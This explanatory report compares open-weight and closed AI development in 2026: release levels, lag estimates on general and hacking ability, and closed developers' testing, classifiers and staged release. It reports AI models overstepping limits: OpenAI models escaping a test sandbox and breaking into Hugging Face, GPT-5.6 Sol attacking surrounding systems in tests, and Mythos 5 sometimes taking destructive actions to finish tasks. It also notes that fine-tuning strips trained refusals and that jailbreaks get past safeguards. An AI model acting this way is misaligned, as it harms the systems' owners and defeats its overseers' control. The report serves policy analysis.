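# Safety and speed in open and closed AI development

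## What is the difference between open and closed AI development?

Companies that build large AI models release them in two main ways. Some keep a model on their own servers and let people use it through a website, an app or a paid connection for software. These are called closed models, and they include Anthropic's Claude and most of OpenAI's GPT models. Other companies publish the model as a file that anyone can download, run and change. These are called open-weight models, and most of the strongest ones in late 2026 come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The choice determines who can use a model and affects what they pay. It also affects safety, because a developer that publishes a model loses most of its ways to stop misuse afterwards.

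### Weights, training and hosted access

A large AI model is a network of simple calculating units. Each connection between two units has a strength, which is a number called a weight. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), an overview of the field by the analyst firm RedMonk.

Training sets the network's weights. The developer feeds the network huge amounts of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each mistake so that the next attempt is a little better. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report* that this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a very large file of numbers, and anyone with a copy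 and enough computing power can run the model.

Fine-tuning is further training, on a much smaller set of examples, that changes how an existing model behaves. Developers use it to turn a raw model into a helpful assistant. They also use it to make the model refuse some requests, such as a request for help with a weapon. So a trained refusal sits in the same numbers as everything else the model has learned, and there is no separate lock. Someone else who holds the weights can simply carry on training in a different direction. (Other safeguards, such as filters that screen requests or checks on who the user is, sit outside the weights, and nobody who downloads the file has to use them.)

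With hosted access, the user sends a request to the company's servers, where the model runs, and receives only the answer, not the model file.

### The range from hosted access to open source

AI developers have many options between keeping a model entirely internal and releasing it in full. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides this range into six levels, and Bengio and colleagues describe a similar scale with examples. Outsiders cannot use the most closed models, such as Google's Flamingo. The next level is hosted access through one application, as with the image generator Midjourney. A developer can go further and offer an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model, as Anthropic did with Claude 4. OpenAI also let customers fine-tune GPT-5 through its API without releasing the weights.

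The next step is the biggest, because the company releases the model's weights. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are at this level. BigScience, a research collaboration, released its 2022 model BLOOM with the training data and code as well, under a licence that restricted some uses. The developer of a fully open-source model releases the weights, data and code without such restrictions.

For most models that people call "open source", developers release only the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, asks for. Fully open models come mostly from research groups. Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) lists Pythia from EleutherAI and OLMo from Ai2 among them, and places Nvidia's Nemotron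 models between the two groups because Nvidia releases much but not all of their data.

Without the training data, outsiders can adjust a model's published weights but cannot retrain the model to produce new ones, as Lawfare pointed out about Meta's Llama 3.2. Many developers probably withhold the data for practical reasons. Most users want to run or adapt a model, and the weights are enough for that. A full data recipe would mainly help rivals who want to train their own model. It would also show exactly which copyrighted works were used, which could lead to lawsuits.

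### What a developer can still do after release

If a developer learns a month after release that people are using its model to write malware, the developer's options depend almost entirely on where the weights are.

| Power | Closed model | Open-weight model after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Watch use | The developer can log requests and answers and flag suspicious ones. | Copies on other people's machines send nothing back. |
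| Filter requests | The developer can block a request before the model answers, or an answer before the user sees it. | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to use a filter. |
| Ban accounts | The developer can shut out a user. | Nobody needs an account to run a downloaded copy. |
| Patch | One update changes the model for every user. | The developer can publish a better version, which users are free to ignore. |
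| Withdraw | The developer can switch the model off. | Download sites can delete their copies, but all the others remain. |

The right-hand column slightly overstates the losses. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can monitor and filter their use. Download sites can also make a model harder to find, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse. Neither measure does much to stop a determined attacker, who can switch hosts or get the file from someone who saved it. The attacker can also remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning, "sometimes with trivial ease", according to *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an AI Frontiers essay that mostly argues for open models.

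Of the five powers, the power to withdraw a model is probably the most serious to lose. A developer can manage without the other four if it knows exactly what its model can do. But people often discover a model's capabilities only after release, when a developer that has published the weights can no longer take them back.

Most of the safety work on an open-weight model happens before publication. One option is to remove dangerous material from the training data, which leaves less for an attacker to bring out. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. The developer can also give outside auditors full access before publication, or use staged release, letting in a small group of users and checking what happens before letting in more.

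Licences also still apply after a model is published, but they are mostly about money. Lambert notes that Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open both require a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and pass a $20 million threshold. Some licences ban harmful uses, but courts have tested few of these terms, and the risk of a breach-of-contract claim is unlikely to deter someone planning a cyberattack.

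The powers in the middle column make a closed model safer only if the developer uses them well. Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, although developers have made progress in stopping them.

### What users gain from the weights

The simplest gain from open models is privacy, because a hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send its records to another company.

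Open-weight models are also usually cheaper, because any hosting company can offer the same model and compete on price. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of a report by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives an example. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a web design test, at a list price of $4.40 per million tokens of output compared with $50 for Fable 5. That is one narrow test, and the discount is often smaller. RedMonk, for example, put the cost of Kimi K3 at about a third of Fable 5's.

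Open weights also give users control over the model. The owner of a copy can fine-tune it on private data or adapt it to a language that no large company has supported. The copy stays the same until the owner changes it, whereas a closed developer can alter or retire a model that its customers depend on. When Amazon (2026) published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, it said that customers had asked for this kind of control.

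Researchers arguably gain the most from open-weight models, because they can look inside a model, alter it and repeat one another's experiments on exactly the same version. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* points out that only people at the company can examine the inner workings of a closed model.

All these gains depend on having somewhere to run the model. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on access to AI systems, points out that weights are of little use without computing infrastructure. Meta advertises Muse Spark Open as a desktop model, but it takes two top-end Mac Studio computers to hold it, and Kimi K3 is too big for nearly anyone to run at home. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, a gap Mozilla attributes to deployment tools rather than the models' abilities.

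### A short history

Early models were normally open. Researchers published the weights of AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, in 2012, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-1 in 2018.

The first well-known exception came in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2. RedMonk says the stated worries included spam and offensive output. OpenAI released smaller versions first and the full weights nine months later, an early case of staged release. Its successor, GPT-3, stayed closed in 2020. By then companies could see how much money these models might make, and RedMonk thinks commercial motives explain at least part of the turn towards closed release.

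Meta took the open approach with LLaMA in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July. The French company Mistral published its first notable model in September. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model in December 2024 and its R1 model in January 2025. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Later that month Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI companies use, briefly lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value as investors began to wonder how cheap open models might affect the industry. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

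Chinese releases led open AI development in 2026. Lambert's timeline lists GLM-5 in February, GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. Kimi K3 came close enough to the best American models that some US officials talked about restricting Chinese open-weight models, and much of the American technology industry signed a letter defending open weights. Moonshot published an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November.

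### Who is on each track in late 2026

The main closed developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on a combined index of benchmarks as of 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was roughly three months behind the closed frontier. Amazon's Ergo was the best American open-weight model.

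Besides Moonshot, the leading Chinese open-weight developers are DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. In Europe, Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, after three more weeks of training (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). American open-weight developers include Nvidia, Thinking Machines and Amazon.

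Several companies develop both open and closed models, usually by selling access to their strongest model and giving away a weaker one. Google trains its open-weight Gemma models on the outputs of its closed Gemini, a method called distillation. OpenAI offers the open gpt-oss alongside its closed GPT models. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta published Muse Spark Open in October but is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder to itself. Of the 96 models that RedMonk was tracking in September, 51% were open in some form.

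### Is open fast and closed safe?

Closed developers keep powers that open ones give up, so a reasonable first guess is that open development is faster and closed development is safer. That guess needs testing, because closed developers may not use those powers carefully.

Closed developers also release models quickly. OpenAI released six in eight weeks in 2026. Its own list of releases has GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November. This pace does not prove that OpenAI skimped on its tests.

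Some open developers test their models before publishing them. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes extra safety training for the open version and an evaluation of the most severe risks against the company's own rules for release. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the models for harmful purposes, as an attacker might, and reported that even these versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. These are the companies' accounts of their own work, and other open developers do much less. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight AI, found large differences in safety practice between developers and no common standard for deciding when to publish.

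The companies disagree about whether open or closed development is riskier. Nvidia's July letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that relying only on closed models is "not inherently safe", since attackers can break into them and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, replied that open-weight models potentially carry more risk, because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply to them and nobody can recall them. He also wrote that testing should determine how large the extra risk is, and asked for mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

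## How far do open models trail closed ones?

A closed developer can watch for misuse and withdraw a model, but those powers protect people only while nobody can download an equally capable model. How long the protection lasts depends on the lag, the time between a closed model first reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. In early December 2026, the lag was about three months on general ability and between four and seven months on hacking.

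The hacking figure comes partly from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, treats the lag as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the strongest closed models can use them to fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards.

### Measuring a lag

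An open-weight model's lag is the time between the first closed model reaching its score and the release of its weights. Raschka measured this with an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level at the start of September, so the lag was 64 days.

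By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, then drops suddenly. Raschka put the release-day lag of some earlier models at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December, so the best American open-weight model was about three months further behind than the best Chinese one.

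This method measures only how long ago closed models first had the abilities that open models have now. The leading closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and nobody can measure how long open developers will take to reach that score until one of them does.

### Turning many tests into one score

A single benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) covers too little to measure a model's general ability, so researchers combine many benchmarks into an index. They can't just average the scores, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have been tested on all of them. A model that gets 60% on a hard test may well be better than one that gets 90% on an easy test.

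The usual solution comes from the statistics of school exams. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government's AI testing centre, explains a simple version. Each model has an unknown ability and each task has an unknown difficulty. The chance that a model succeeds at a task depends only on the difference between the two:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

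If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. If ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time, and at two units, 88%. CAISI used results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks and had a computer look for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results at once. A model that was not run on some benchmarks still gets an ability score, because other models' results show the difficulty of the ones it did take.

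The research group Epoch AI uses the same principle for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. On this index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

These scores are rough. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the open-weight Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, with a plausible range of 148 to 159, and the closed Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5, with a range of 151 to 161. Because the ranges overlap so much, Epoch needs a rule for what counts as catching up, and the one it uses is generous to open models. It recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores and counts an open model as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of those runs.

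How a study treats near-ties can change its estimate of the lag by months. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model when Meta released Llama in July 2024, so by that measure the lag was zero. Raschka calculated a 71-day lag for the same model by using a different index and counting back to the first closed model that reached Llama's score.

### The estimates so far

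Epoch, AISI and CAISI have published most of the careful estimates. Two of the newest are about hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch's estimate in October 2026, and AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* that December.

| Date | Source | Ability | Lag | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months | Average since January 2023 |
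| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months | Average for January to May 2026 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General | 6 months | GLM-5.2 at release |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking | 4 months | GLM-5.2 at release |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | GLM-5.2 at release |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | GLM-5.3 in October |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 3 months | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December |
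| December 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 5 months | Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out |

**General ability.** In an October 2025 estimate, Epoch measured how long open models took to match each score reached by the best closed models. The average was 3.5 months, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag also varied a lot between models. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Llama 3.1 405B had no lag until OpenAI released o1-mini.

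In May 2026 Epoch took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and measured how long ago the closed frontier had last been within that model's reach. The lag averaged four months, or six if an open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one to count as having caught up. The average difference in score was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

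The increase in Epoch's estimate from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened, because Epoch had changed its method and four months is well within the uncertainty of the first estimate.

CAISI's figures come from a single model. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI found its general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. That six-month lag matches Epoch's stricter estimate.

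**Hacking.** AISI tested GLM-5.2 in two ways. The first used 70 short tasks that each need a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

The second was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

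AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so open models had narrowed the gap. Its December results suggest that the lag has stayed about the same since then. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, the leading closed model of June 2026, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither model completed the hardest one.

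Epoch AI's October estimate uses a cybersecurity version of its index, built from about fifteen benchmarks. Most of these test how well a model can write exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that GLM-5.3 scores 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The closed leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both score 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

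Most of the difference between Epoch's estimate of 6 to 7 months and AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 is probably due to timing. AISI counted up to the day the open model came out, while Epoch counted up to October, when GLM-5.3 was already about two months old. Without those two months, the two estimates are roughly the same.

### Why the estimates differ

The size of the gap depends most on the task. When Moonshot published its weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind on Raschka's general index and five months behind on AISI's simulated attacks. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind on the general index. But *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% on a test of cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. CAISI, however, found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on hacking than on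 general ability.

Kimi K3 also did much better on some kinds of ordinary work than on others. Mozilla reports that the model led a public ranking for building websites and nearly tied with the best closed model on tasks in a computer terminal. On professional knowledge work it was 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. Companies reported most of these results themselves. In September Epoch AI found that open models were about seven months behind closed ones at reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. So an index with a lot of web development will show a short lag, and including more hacking or visual reasoning will usually lengthen it.

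Leaked or targeted benchmarks make the lag look too short. If a benchmark's questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data. A developer can also keep adjusting a model until it does well on the tests that everyone reports. Closed developers do this too, but Epoch thinks that open developers probably do it more, because their models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit that explanation:

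| Benchmark | Task | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | Private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported problems in real software | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| ExploitBench | Write exploits for a browser component | Public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
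| OTIS AIME 2025 | Solve competition maths problems | Public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public software benchmark and by 36 points on the private one. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Secrecy doesn't explain everything in the table. ExploitBench is public and still shows a large gap, probably because it is hard. All three models score above 97% on the maths test, so it can't show much of a gap between them. Old, easy benchmarks therefore make the lag look shorter than it is. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues, for a similar reason, against judging models from every period on one fixed set of benchmarks.

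The most direct evidence on leaked questions comes from a 2026 comparison of eight private and nine public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers set score thresholds, usually at every 5 percentage points, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open model crossed each one. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

The estimate of 8 to 10 months may be somewhat too high. People who run private benchmarks often test Chinese models through an outside hosting company, so that the developer never sees the questions. Faulty hosting can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. The benchmarks also covered more closed models than open ones, which gave closed models more chances to cross a threshold early by luck.

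Even private benchmarks are tests, though, and real work is messier. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that closed models did best on the well-defined tasks, like coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those. The trial was small, but it suggests that the lag on real work is longer than most benchmarks imply.

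Third, some estimates are averages and others are latest values. The measured lag is low on the day a strong open model comes out and high just before the next one, and an average over several months falls in between. On 1 September, for example, Mozilla found the best open model 5 points behind on Epoch's index, compared with Epoch's average of 8 points for January to May. That doesn't show that the gap had narrowed for good, since Kimi K3 had come out only weeks before. But long averages give weight to models nobody uses any more. Epoch's three-month figure, for instance, reached back to the days of GPT-4.

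Unreleased closed models also make the measured lag too short. The lag is normally measured from a closed model's public release, but the developer has the model earlier, and sometimes selected customers do too. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to everyone on 13 October, so measuring from the earlier date adds 13 days to any lag behind that model. If a company withholds its best model for months, the error is much larger, and outsiders can't correct for it.

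Open developers have a similar delay. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but didn't publish the weights until November. The lag to October is a better measure of how good Moonshot's researchers are, but the lag to November matters more for safety, because people couldn't remove the model's safeguards until they had the weights.

Most of these errors make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. These include leaked questions, easy tests, unreleased models and Epoch's generous rule for ties. Poor hosting is the clearest error in the other direction, and AISI also says it did little to get the best out of the open models it tested. The true lag on demanding work is therefore probably longer than the headline three or four months. Six months seems a reasonable guess, and even nine is believable given the private benchmarks.

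The lags above are for the largest open models, which need expensive hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. Open models also have a price advantage. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and the closed Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, at the developers' advertised prices. A user on a fixed budget could therefore give the open model more than twice as many attempts.

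### From months to ability

How much more closed models can do than open ones depends on both the lag in months and how fast frontier models are improving.

The most useful measure here is the time horizon, from the evaluation group METR. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours. On a newer and harder set of tasks, the best public models reached up to 27 hours in November 2026.

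Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so the usual way to describe their growth is by doubling time. If the doubling time is steady, a lag converts into a ratio:

frontier time horizon ÷ open time horizon = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, and that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore 0.8 doublings (4.4 ÷ 5.5), so the best closed model could handle tasks 1.74 times (2^0.8) as long as the best open model could. If the closed model's limit is 12 hours, the open model's is about 7.

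But a doubling time of 5.5 months now looks too long. Going from one hour to 12 in the 11 months before February 2026 takes about three and a half doublings, or one about every three months. That calculation uses only two models, and estimates for single models are noisy, so METR's own trend is better evidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

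With the faster doubling time, the same lag of 4.4 months is 1.22 doublings, so the closed model's time horizon would be 2^1.22, or 2.3, times as long as the open model's. If the closed model had a time horizon of 27 hours, the open model's would be about 12 hours, compared with 15 or 16 hours at the slower pace.

| Lag | Ratio if time horizons double every 5.5 months | Ratio if they double every 3.6 months |
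|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 4.4 months | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 9 months | 3.1 | 5.7 |

The conversion's accuracy depends on its assumptions. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so the ratios are weak evidence about other kinds of work, such as legal work. A time horizon is also the task length at which the model fails half the time, which is too often for many jobs.

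People who accept the same lag can still disagree about whether open models are keeping up, because the difference in ability grows whenever progress speeds up, even if the lag stays constant. To stay within a factor of 1.74 of closed models at METR's newer pace, open developers would have to cut their lag from 4.4 months to 2.9.

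## How do closed developers control a release, and what makes them hurry?

A lead of a few months over open models gives a closed developer time to test a new model and build safeguards before anyone can download an equivalent. The developer decides how much of that time to use. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its most capable class of model from the public for about two months, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Both delays were short, and both companies had strong commercial reasons not to extend them.

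### The steps of a controlled release

A developer first tests what the model can do, focusing on dangerous abilities such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which came out on 9 June, describes these tests in detail. Anthropic ran many of the weapons tests on a version of the model without its trained refusals, because refusals would hide what the model can do. In one trial, seven chemists with PhDs used the model to work on plans involving a new chemical agent, while three others had only the internet. Outside experts graded the results. The model helped significantly, but the size of the effect is very uncertain because the comparison group had only three people.

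The developer then compares the results with the thresholds in its safety framework, the published rules for which capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or delays. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Thresholds are usually described in words. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's lower threshold is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a known kind of weapon. Its higher threshold is a model that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new one.

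Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as past the lower threshold. It decided that the model fell short of the higher one, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. No test score settles such a question, so the decision falls to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who works for the company that wants to sell the model.

When a model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards. Besides trained refusals and user checks, Anthropic and OpenAI run classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for signs of misuse. Testers then try to get past these defences with jailbreaks, tricks for making a model do what it should refuse. According to Anthropic, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, one that would work on almost any request, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

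Closed developers also release models in stages and monitor them. Anthropic keeps records of all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI also monitors models during training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated checks for signs of data theft or unauthorised access. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

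In the last step, the developer widens access to the model or withdraws it. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in a break-in at Hugging Face. Governments can also force a withdrawal. A US order kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline from 12 June to 1 July.

Developers and reporters have published the length of some of these steps:

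| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access before a public version | Anthropic's Mythos-class models, early April to 9 June 2026 | About two months |
| Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold | OpenAI's Astra, 7 August to 1 September 2026 | 25 days |
| Pausing training to improve security | OpenAI's latest models, summer 2026 | Two weeks |
| Outside review of a risk report | Anthropic's policy from February 2026 | 30 days |
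| Alerting staff once monitoring finds a problem | OpenAI's target for its own research | 30 minutes |

### One model, two products

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its first Mythos-class model, Mythos Preview, only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. Two months later it released a version for everyone, Fable 5. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, but Anthropic puts extra classifiers around Fable 5 and lifts some of them for the vetted organisations that use Mythos 5.

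If someone asks Fable 5 for help with hacking, for example, the classifiers pass the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. Companies that connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal instead, unless they choose to fall back to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's early data, the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In its tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, but nobody in those tests was trying to evade them.

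Anthropic made the filters broad so that it could launch sooner. The filters sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones. A filter that can distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone designing a dangerous virus probably takes much longer to build than one that catches both. So hurrying mainly hurt legitimate users, who got weaker answers. That is better than launching with a filter that lets attackers through, but only if the broad filter is hard to evade.

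One of the classifiers also protects Anthropic's business. It blocks help with building frontier AI models, such as designing chips or setting up large training runs. Anthropic says it worries that Fable 5 could speed up developers without comparable safeguards. But the classifier also stops rivals from using Anthropic's best model to compete with it, which Anthropic's terms of service already banned. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive mattered.

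Mythos 5 went first to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists, with the biology filters off but the hacking filters on. It also promised wider access for security organisations, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported no clear timeline. Anthropic kept the split for version 5.1. By then it was also using Mythos 5.1 to run Claude Security, a product available to all its enterprise customers. These customers could benefit from the model's hacking skill but couldn't direct it themselves.

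OpenAI planned a similar arrangement for Astra, its most capable model of the summer. Ordinary users would get the model with its advanced hacking abilities restricted. A small group of testers would get access to those abilities first, and then defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue would.

An open-weight developer couldn't split a model in this way, because anyone who downloaded Fable 5 would have Mythos 5 as well.

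### OpenAI's August pause

In July OpenAI disclosed that, during a test of hacking ability, some of its models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted software, and broken into parts of Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let the work resume in stages. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to release.

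Astra had no part in the break-in, but on 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

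OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September Astra had combined previously unknown flaws to take over a computer when its browser opened a file. By then OpenAI had also concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. It had restarted its largest training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

Most of the evidence for those safeguards came from OpenAI's own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which left about one request in twelve for Astra's outer filters to catch. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident to test whether the models would attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

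It isn't clear how much the safety framework contributed to the pause. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached Critical, and that the company had never before paused any development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, but by its own account the first restrictions came immediately after the break-in, before the finding about Astra. The break-in probably did more than the Critical threshold to stop the training, though the threshold did lead to stricter rules afterwards, including monitoring of all use of Astra with tools.

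A few days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and maintained that it didn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in the report. The contrast surprised people, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner thought OpenAI's pause was a good sign. She thought labs should take enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety rather than wait for a fixed period.

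### What rewards care

A closed developer can charge for controlled access. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched at twice the price of Opus 4.8, and Mythos Preview had cost more than twice as much as either. Anthropic couldn't have kept prices that high if other companies had been free to host the same models. So control over the weights protects the company's income as well as its safeguards. But even a careless developer would get this financial benefit from keeping its models closed.

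Business customers give developers a more direct reason to be careful. A company that lets a model work on its files and software needs to know that the model won't damage them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a task. But customers also dislike some safety measures. False alarms interrupt their work, and Anthropic's 30-day record-keeping applies to their data.

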